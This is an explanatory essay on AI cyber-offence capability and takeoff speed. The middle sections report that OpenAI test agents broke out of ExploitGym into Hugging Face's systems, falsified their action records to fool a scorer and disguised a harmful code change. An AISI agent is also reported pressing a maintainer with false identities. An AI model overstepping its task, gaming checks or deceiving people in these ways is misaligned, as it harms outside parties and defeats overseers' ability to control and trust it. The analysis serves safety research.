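The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI told the models to attack and gave them initial access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. They therefore never had to consider what a defender might notice or do in response. The test measures skill against a passive system and can't show whether a model would cope with an active defender.

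AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results may understate the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. AISI said it would build harder tests with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

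### How fast the technical skill has grown

Two simulated networks are too few to establish a trend, so AISI measures the rate of progress on a larger set of shorter, self-contained tasks. It uses these to calculate a time horizon, as METR does for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80 per cent reliability.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its length at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI didn't yet know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

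The February estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months. The larger problem is that only six tasks are hard enough to take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which lowers scores. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

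A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models alongside ten security professionals. It estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both studies found that progress had sped up, and because they used different tasks, the small difference between 4.7 and 5.7 months probably doesn't mean much.

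All these figures describe how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software that doesn't react to the attack. They are a good guide to how quickly models are improving at that task, but there is no equivalent figure for how quickly models are learning to predict what a defender will do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be taking a security test inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. Although the test's creators meant every task to be solvable, they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible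 tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol.

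The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to OpenAI, however, they began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service in May, and staff found the activity in late June after a security alert but decided not to stop the test. In early July the agents' heavy use made the service fail. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for others in the service and asked for help.

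On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the agents extracted data from one of the company's servers, and by late afternoon they were running their own commands there. They then reached other parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. It announced the intrusion three days later and reported it to law enforcement, still without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

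This was a harder test than AISI's simulation in one important respect, because Hugging Face was a working company that detected the intruders and responded. But the agents had done most of their work before it shut them out. A large share of them, including the main organisers of the attack, had already stopped running at about the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended them. The agents therefore faced a responding defender only briefly, and without most of their strongest members.

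Early accounts said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026), for instance, reported that they were searching for them in Hugging Face's datasets. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". He thought it was exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously.

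Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how they were being scored. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, including about 60 for which this was the main motive. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The motives overlapped, and the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, which gave them little reason to look for one.

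### An examiner who wasn't there

The agents' best-documented attempt to outwit anyone targeted this scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any of their tasks. They didn't think this was enough, because they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained the flag by a route other than the intended one.

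The agents planned around what they thought the scorer would see. If the flag appeared in an agent's record before a convincing break-in, the record would reveal to the scorer that the agent had cheated. Agents called any agent with such a record "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag. Others developed ways to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified entries in 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, although all the entries they found were small trials.

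Hundreds of agents broke into a company largely to learn how to fool an observer that didn't exist. OpenAI had never switched on a check of this kind, so any agent could have submitted the flag it had calculated and passed.

Their mistake was understandable, since the check was in the published paper and they had no easy way to find out whether OpenAI used it. An agent stopped running after it submitted its answer, so it couldn't report its score. The agents tried to get around this by leaving small programs that would send a message to the board when scoring began. One of these eventually revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but this wasn't enough to correct the false belief.

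This fits the results from hide-and-seek, where GPT-5.4 chose well when told its opponent's belief and badly when it had to infer it. The agents had a written description of their examiner and planned sensibly from it, but the description was wrong for OpenAI's version of the test. They took great care over the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning, where many of them had openly discussed cheating. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. Training may have taught the agents that nobody marks them on their reasoning, in which case they ignored the risk more out of habit than from a judgement about this examiner.

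### Working with other agents

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined, although some may have helped only briefly. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One explained why it was carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

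The agents cooperated in fairly elaborate ways. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Agents took on particular areas of work and developed conventions for claiming a shared resource, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. When one agent's contribution disappeared and its owner didn't answer, a teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown to give others time to object, and replaced the missing contribution. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

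Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Certain experiments were likely to ruin the task of whoever ran them, so the organisers appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One agent agreed to run such an experiment, then tried to postpone it. Another agent told the volunteer that it was already poisoned and so had nothing to lose, while the result could "save hundreds". The volunteer seems to have gone ahead reluctantly.

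The recruiter chose an argument that suited the other agent's situation, which suggests it had some understanding of what would persuade that agent. However, nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so a recruiter could find a persuasive argument by asking what would persuade itself. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this similarity may also explain why agents immediately understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. Predicting a copy of yourself is much easier than predicting a stranger, as the attack on KataGo also showed, so these agents would find a human defender harder to predict than each other.

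Even with copies of themselves, the agents misjudged what others knew. One proposed a risky action, gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent, though they had hardly had time to see the message. The better-informed players in the word game of Rocca and colleagues made much the same mistake when they failed to allow for what their partner didn't know.

The agents did prepare for one kind of adversary, an impersonator. On 13 July one of them accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Another realised that someone could do this on purpose. Some of the agents then adopted digital signatures, which let a reader check that a message came from its supposed author. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages. This was a real precaution against deception, but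 it followed an accident, and at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. But by 13 July it hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer, and they can't tell how much of its activity helped and how much was a distraction. An OpenAI researcher also said the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so these agents may not have had to work out for themselves that cooperation was useful.

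### People who could respond

The agents often thought about how to get past automated security checks, but usually only when a check blocked their next step. Wijk and colleagues found very few cases of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, and most of those were weak.

The clearest examples involve how an agent's actions would look to others. One agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a temporary diagnostic test. Another, which wanted access to a restricted dataset, had several stolen identities and picked the account that looked most established because its request was more likely to succeed. A third considered keeping a method to itself for a while, in case a rush of other agents using it led somebody to fix the weakness. It was anticipating the other side's reaction, though it may not have had a person in mind.

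When the defenders did act, some agents failed to recognise it. After Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, one agent received an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover. Another correctly reported that its credential no longer worked, but didn't mention that someone might have cancelled it deliberately. These few examples come from after the main organisers had gone, so they don't show how the strongest agents would have handled a determined defender.

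The agents had at least one chance to try persuading a person. One gained access to an email account and considered politely emailing the owner of a private dataset for permission to use it. It asked the board for consent, but another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected had itself found the exposed credentials used in the attack, so it objected selectively. The incident shows that an agent thought of influencing a person and considered how the email might look to them. Since the email was never sent, there is no evidence about whether the agents could have predicted the reply or adapted to it.

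The investigation's limits matter because its most important finding is that something was mostly absent. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't run the main model themselves and could study only events up to 13 July. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search transcripts far too long for them to read. Sol had taken part in the attack, and its accounts tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it was studying. Its account of the harmful code change, for example, did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. Wijk and colleagues warn that their searches could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

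A simpler reason for caution is that the agents saw no sign of resistance for most of the attack, so they had little reason to think about human defenders. An agent that never mentions defenders may be unable to predict them, or may just have noticed that none are active. We can't tell which explanation is right from the transcripts or from the results on AISI's undefended network.

In AISI's own test runs in the summer of 2026, an agent used false identities to press a software maintainer, someone who decides which changes go into a program, to accept its code. The maintainer refused. The agent was trying to control what the maintainer believed about who was asking, which searching a network for weaknesses doesn't require. But a swindler can try the same trick on anyone without understanding that person. Better evidence of adversarial modelling would be an agent that worked out why the maintainer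 had refused and changed its approach to address that objection.

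## Whether steady gains can add up to a sudden change

Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 30 per cent of attempts in April 2026 and 60 per cent in May. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, so chance may explain much of the difference. If the rise was real, a small improvement at each step would have been enough to double the success rate. Much of the argument over whether AI will change suddenly concerns cases like this, in which steady gains in a skill produce a sudden change in results.

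### Many steps, one outcome

The formula *pⁿ*, used earlier to work out how long a plan an agent can finish, also shows what happens when the number of steps *n* stays fixed and the success rate per step *p* rises. For 32 steps:

30% overall: *p* = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

60% overall: *p* = 0.60^(1/32) ≈ 0.984

Raising the success rate of each step by two percentage points doubles the number of completed attacks. That gain is larger than it sounds, because the error rate per step has to fall by more than half, from 3.7 per cent to 1.6.

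| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Someone who counted only completed attacks would see almost none while reliability rose from 80 to 90 per cent, and then a sharp increase as it rose from 90 to 99.

How sudden this is in calendar time depends on how quickly the error rate falls. Suppose the error rate per step halves every year. The agent must cut it to about a twentieth of its starting value to go from completing 10 per cent of attacks to completing 90 per cent. This would take roughly four and a half years. On this assumption, adding steps delays the rise without making it steeper. A task of 1,000 steps would begin the same rise about five years later. Errors may be falling much faster. If failures come at a constant rate and time horizons double every four months, as some recent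 estimates suggest, the rise takes about a year and a half, which a company might find alarmingly quick but could still observe as it happened.

The calculation assumes that the steps are equally hard, that success at one does not change the chance of success at another, and that a single failure ends the attempt. Real tasks violate all three assumptions, and some of these violations make sudden change more likely.

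When some steps of a task are much harder than others, improvement on a single step can sharply raise the completion rate. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time at each of 31 steps and 5 per cent of the time at the remaining one completes about 4 per cent of its attempts. If its success rate on that step rises to 90 per cent, it completes about 66 per cent. The 32-step attack may have had such bottlenecks. If its steps had been equally hard, a 30 per cent completion rate would mean that failed attempts stopped after about 12 steps on average. They got through about 18, which suggests that the hardest steps came late, but seven failed attempts are too few to establish this.

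Retries matter even more. If an agent that is 90 per cent reliable at each step learns to notice when a step has failed and try it once more, its reliability per step rises to 99 per cent. Because this one skill improves every step, the agent's completion rate rises from 3.4 per cent to 72 per cent. Something similar probably happened when GPT-5.6 Sol finished a whole ARC-AGI-3 game after OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between turns.

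Dependence between steps can work in either direction. If an agent understands one kind of network thoroughly and another not at all, its overall success rate depends mostly on how many of each kind it meets, and improves only when it learns the second kind. Against an active defender, one mistake makes the later steps harder, because a defender who notices it starts looking for its source.

Contests between opponents magnify small advantages in another way. Suppose two players are evenly matched at hide-and-seek, and whoever wins more of 101 rounds wins the match. If one of them learns to predict the other slightly better and wins 55 per cent of rounds, that player wins about 84 per cent of matches. At 60 per cent of rounds, it wins about 98 per cent. A modest improvement in modelling an opponent could therefore turn an even contest into one that the opponent almost always loses, provided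 that the opponent doesn't improve too.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A similar effect led to one of the best-known disputes about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. If abilities can appear like this, a developer who trains a somewhat larger model might get a dangerous skill that no earlier model showed signs of.

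Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has four digits and the model gets a mark only if all four are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores about 6 per cent, and if it gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time, it scores about 66 per cent. When nearly correct answers also earn credit, the score climbs steadily over the same range.

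"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that small models appeared to score zero partly because the tests had too few questions. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score nothing on a test of a hundred. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

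Later work suggests that the choice of scoring rule explains many of the jumps but not all. Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction passed a certain point, and then they improved, even under smoother scoring rules.

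In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace and colleagues found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. They could sometimes use this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability without the extra training. A sudden rise in ability may therefore be predictable by someone who knows which task to test, but that is hard to know for a danger nobody has thought of.

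A jump that appears only under a strict measure can still do harm, because the strict measure is often the one that matters. A thief who gets nine of a password's ten characters right still can't open the account. The steady improvement in the thief's guesses matters to the account's owner only because a record of them would have given a warning.

For adversarial modelling, such a record would have to track forecasts separately from wins, as Xie and colleagues did in hide-and-seek. A model's estimates in that game can become much more accurate without changing any of its choices, as long as they stay on the wrong side of 50 per cent. Its wins may rise quickly once the estimates cross 50 per cent. Without forecast scores for successive leading models, a rise in adversarial modelling skill could come as a surprise even if it has been building for years.

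### A bend in the trend

A measure that combines many tests is less likely to jump because of a quirk in any one of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It places models on a single scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table gives some of the records Epoch AI lists.

| Model | Release | Index |
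|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The pace rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, according to an analysis by Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizons began to grow about 40 per cent faster in October 2024. The change roughly coincided with the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Since those models appeared, according to Epoch AI, the record has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year, while models without such reasoning have gained 6 points a year.

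The record also rose unusually fast in the second half of 2024, gaining 12.7 points in six months. At 8 points a year, that gain would have taken about 19 months. The acceleration is real, but tiny compared with the jumps in AI Impacts' history of technology that equalled a century of progress at the previous rate.

The evidence for a break has some weaknesses. Epoch AI's estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier pace is hard to determine. Epoch also looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three. On the fourth, a programming test called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted the results best. That test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't concentrated on. It also has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so a change could easily have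 gone undetected.

There is no sign of a second break in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra, released in September, a score of 166. Three months of progress at 14 points a year from June's record would give almost exactly that score, although Epoch revises its scores slightly between editions.

An index can rise steadily while particular abilities change abruptly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out two weeks apart in July 2026 and score within a point of each other on the index, but Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on that test, though it is only about four points ahead on the index. ARC-AGI-3's squared formula exaggerates these differences, but they are too large to be due to the formula alone.

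The index that summer did not show one of the year's largest changes in what models could do. An ability that few benchmarks test, such as working out what an opponent secretly believes, could change just as much without altering the index's trend.

### Chain reactions and brains

In some systems, a small change in a cause produces a different kind of outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use the example of nuclear fission in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*. In a lump of uranium, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one further neutron, but grows until something stops it if the average is slightly more than one.

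If a nuclear chain reaction starts with a million neutrons and each generation is 99 per cent as large as the one before, about 43 neutrons remain after a thousand generations. If each generation is 101 per cent as large, there are about 21 billion. Adding a little uranium can move the reaction from the first case to the second without changing how an atom splits. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a threshold effect, meaning a large change in outcome produced by a small further change in an underlying quantity.

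A completion rate on a 32-step task can't show runaway growth, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. Such growth needs a process whose output feeds back into it, and the obvious candidate is AI that helps to build better AI, which the next section examines. But Yudkowsky and Soares think thresholds may exist even without such feedback, and their main evidence is human evolution.

A human brain and a chimpanzee brain have the same main parts. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some differences in wiring, but no extra module for engineering that would explain why only humans have been to the Moon. The main visible difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. They reached that size gradually, but the resulting gap in power opened very quickly by evolution's standards. Some argue that if slow growth in one kind of brain could produce this gap, the same can probably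 happen with AI.

They don't claim to know what the threshold was. It could have been language, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough before any of them was much use. If it was a mixture, the history of our species would resemble the 32-step task with one bad step. They suggest that AI could be missing long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and that once a developer supplies it, the other abilities could suddenly become far more useful. They also think that thresholds matter little to their larger claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, since slow progress would also lead to superintelligence. In their view, thresholds do affect how long people can safely wait before acting.

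The part of the argument about size has become harder to apply to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares put GPT-2 at about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate, at about 1.8 trillion. That is a thousandfold increase in four years, or about five fourfold increases. Models became far more useful over that period, but no change resembled the gap between chimpanzees and people. Yudkowsky and Soares can correctly answer that nobody knows where the threshold lies, but then we can't use the analogy to predict whether the next fourfold increase will matter more than the last five did.

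### Was evolution trying?

Paul Christiano, whose use of "slow takeoff" came up earlier, thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading for another reason. In a reply that the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), he argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. The abilities a chimpanzee needs to succeed only partly overlap with the abilities these require. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but evolution didn't favour those changes because they did little for survival. Once such changes did begin to improve survival, progress looked abrupt.

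Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares the leap in ability from chimpanzees to humans to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but the jump mainly reflects the earlier neglect. Christiano thinks AI companies are unlikely to neglect an obvious source of useful ability for so long, because they are trying to build useful systems and competing to sell them. On his view, their equivalent of a chimpanzee should already be doing a good deal of valuable work.

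Ngo splits this reply into two claims and doubts both. He gives about a 50 per cent chance that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along, and a 30 per cent chance that AI developers, unlike evolution, will keep pursuing whatever makes their systems more capable.

On the first claim, he points out that culture may become useful rather suddenly. Suppose one animal copies a skill from another correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the chain breaks at the first bad copy. The skill then passes through ten animals on average before it is lost. At 95 per cent it passes through 20, and at 99 per cent through 100. This is the same arithmetic as for many steps. A species that gradually becomes a better imitator might therefore get little from culture for a long time and then a great deal, even if evolution had favoured imitation throughout.

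A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so each might cross its threshold at a different time and the total number of skills could still rise smoothly. Ngo agreed that his argument wasn't conclusive, but thought accurate copying matters more when some skills have to be learned before others.

He took another explanation for the chimpanzees' lack of culture just as seriously, and it supports Christiano's view. Language is useless to a single animal because it needs a speaker and a listener who trusts the speaker. Evolution acts mostly on individuals, so an ability that helps only when several animals share it may have been hard to evolve. In that case there was a neglected opportunity, and a breeder who selected chimpanzees for culture might have made steady progress.

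He doubts the second claim partly because researchers also neglect good ideas, as they did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a famous critical book in 1969. If computing power keeps growing while an idea is neglected, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone finally tries it. Developers may also be unable to train directly for the ability they want. If they train systems on whatever is easy to score and hope that the skill carries over, they could miss an important ability for much the same reason that evolution did.

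Christiano's reply depends on both claims being true. Another commenter pointed out that Ngo's estimates, taken at face value, give the reply only about a 15 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.3) of being right, and that this should have moved Ngo a long way towards expecting a sudden takeoff. Ngo said that he had moved only slightly. He thought that after several rounds of argument and counterargument, people should have little confidence that they are still discussing the right question.

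Reasoning models, which came after Ngo wrote, offer a small test of this dispute. The idea behind them is fairly simple: let a model work through a problem before answering, and reward it for getting the answer right. Developers had large language models for several years before they made this work well, which supports Ngo's view that people can overlook useful changes. When they did, the index gained about a year and a half of progress in six months and then continued at a faster pace. That is closer to the change Christiano expects than to the arrival of a new species.

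### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might work more like the human brain, expects a much more sudden change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a fairly simple method of learning and acting underlies general intelligence, that nobody has found it yet, and that language models don't have it.

His evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it is essentially one learning method applied everywhere. The instructions for building it have to fit into the human genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet this one design allowed humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. People can also get better at controlling an unfamiliar robot from a distance after a few hours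 of practice, without anyone redesigning their brains. A machine with the same method could likewise learn new areas of work for itself, whereas today developers have to prepare systems for each one.

Byrnes guesses that once a system of this kind did anything that looked like general intelligence, making it superhuman in nearly every field would take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research. Thirty person-years is two years of work for a team of fifteen. He says that the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models. He guesses that the change would take at most about two years, and that a single training run might be enough. He also guesses that training such a system to human level would need only about one gaming computer's graphics card.

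Byrnes explains why the last stretch would be so short by contrasting two ways of becoming competent. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating human writing, which makes it useful early but, he thinks, makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at chess and Go, and would look unimpressive for most of its development, especially beside language models. But whatever allowed it to reach human level would probably carry it further, just as AlphaZero needed little more work to go well beyond the standard of a skilled player than to reach it.

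The comparison with board games is less favourable to him on adversaries. KataGo, which learns in a similar way to AlphaZero, was far above human level when it lost to the ring attacks. A brain-like system might not have such blind spots, since people don't seem to have them, but AlphaZero's record gives no reason to expect a system without them.

Byrnes thinks a far better method could remain undiscovered because simple ideas can be hard to find. The obvious objection is that someone would have found it by now, given how much money it would make, and he concedes that technologies with so much profit at stake rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. But people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a clear framework. Neuroscientists have also spent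 decades on the cortex without working out how it learns. This shows that something is left to discover, but not that the discovery will be simple or that little work will remain after it.

Christiano's way of thinking suggests a more difficult objection. Byrnes expects machines to surpass people partly because they can be larger and faster, and because developers can copy them. But developers could use those advantages earlier, to make up for weaknesses in a system that isn't yet as good as a person. The first useful versions would then be big, fast and flawed, and the flaws would disappear gradually. Byrnes answers that gradual progress would require a flaw that leaves the system impressive enough to count as a step towards general intelligence, but stops it from becoming superhuman even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one.

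That answer is weaker than it looks, because people often can't name a bottleneck until they reach it. Reliability over long tasks may be one. Language models impressed people for years while still making too many errors to finish a long piece of work. Byrnes would reply that language models are the wrong comparison, since people start companies and carry out other long projects with the brains they already have.

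The disagreement with people who expect fast progress from language models is clearest in a formula that he takes from Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

In the *AI 2027* scenario, takeoff is fast because the effort becomes enormous, even though improvement gets steadily harder. Byrnes's fast takeoff instead depends on the right method, which would make improvement so easy that an ordinary amount of effort would be enough.

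Byrnes expects a sudden change because he doubts that language models will ever match human intelligence. Many people who share that doubt conclude instead that there is plenty of time. But people could follow progress towards superintelligence on charts like Epoch's only if language models led all the way there. If a different method gets there first, systems built with it will score badly on every test until shortly before they surpass everyone. Byrnes expects that developers might not even release an intermediate version, because improving it would be a better use of their time. A sudden change need not come soon, and he put general AI of this kind probably 5 to 25 years away.

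His view of language models has shifted a little since. Early in 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he shouldn't have said they would "plateau", since even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He admitted he would probably have been surprised by how much they could do. But he still thought they would never match people in some respects, and that they struggled more the further a task was from anything in their training data.

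The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores later that year counts somewhat against that last claim. Learning a small game is much easier than founding a business, so the results don't refute him, but they suggest that the weakness he described is shrinking faster than one would expect if it were permanent.

An AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes's essay thought his scenario possible but unlikely. The researcher gave about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with modest computing power would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group built powerful AI. The researcher thought a less extreme surprise was more plausible, giving about a 10 per cent chance that some new idea would produce at least two years' worth of progress at once before AI could fully automate AI research.

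The researcher also argued that the enormous investment in AI is evidence for gradual change. People who expected gradual change had predicted the investment, while the view that change would be sudden implied almost nothing about it, so the researcher counted it as evidence of about two to one against a sudden change. On that estimate, someone who had thought a sudden change 50 per cent likely would now think it about 33 per cent likely, and someone who had thought it 90 per cent likely would still think it about 82 per cent likely.

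## Whether AI research done by AI would shorten the transition

In the first section's warehouse example, steady progress in intruder programs gave the owners nine months between their first worry and disaster. If the programs' makers used AI to do their research and progress went twice as fast, the owners would have four and a half months. If each improvement also brought the next one sooner, they would have even less time, and they couldn't work out how much less from the old trend.

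### How the loop works

AI companies improve their systems by using more computing power or better software, which here means everything except the chips, including training methods and data. A better model can take over more of the software research, which then goes faster and produces an even better model, and so on. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last.

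Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) weighs these two forces with a simple model. It assumes AI can already do all the research and the supply of chips never grows. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. How long the next doubling takes depends on how much harder it is than the first.

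| Doubling | AI researchers | Work triples each time | Work grows by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

If the work needed for each doubling triples from one to the next, it outgrows the workforce and progress slows. If it grows by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The total time then never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are, so the formula gives infinite progress by that date. Forethought expects physical limits to stop the process earlier, but doesn't know how much earlier.

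Forethought's measure of returns to research, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If each doubling takes *f* times as much work as the last, then

*r* = ln 2 / ln *f*

This gives about 0.63 for the first case and 1.7 for the second. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Even progress that is slowing down can be quick. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves 32-fold in about ten months. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the same improvement takes about ten weeks. Forethought thinks the slower case is roughly as fast as AI progress today, but that progress would start from systems that can already do all of AI research.

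The value of *r* alone doesn't determine how quickly research speeds up, because a gain in capability takes time to make research faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds this delay. If each cycle of improvement makes research 20 per cent faster, research is 44 per cent faster after a year of six-month cycles, and almost nine times as fast after a year of one-month cycles.

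### More researchers, the same chips

Forethought takes its estimates of *r* largely from work by Epoch AI on how quickly software improved as the number of researchers grew. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. Forethought adjusts upwards for improvements not included in these figures, such as new abilities, and arrives at a rough range of 1 to 4.

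All of this progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. If a thousand times as many researchers shared the same chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

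There is a further worry, that better algorithms may only help much when there is enough computing power to run them at a large scale. Past improvements did help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power used for training:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* stops growing, better algorithms stop helping once *A* reaches *T*. However, the pattern may have arisen only because companies kept buying more chips and so had little reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed size.

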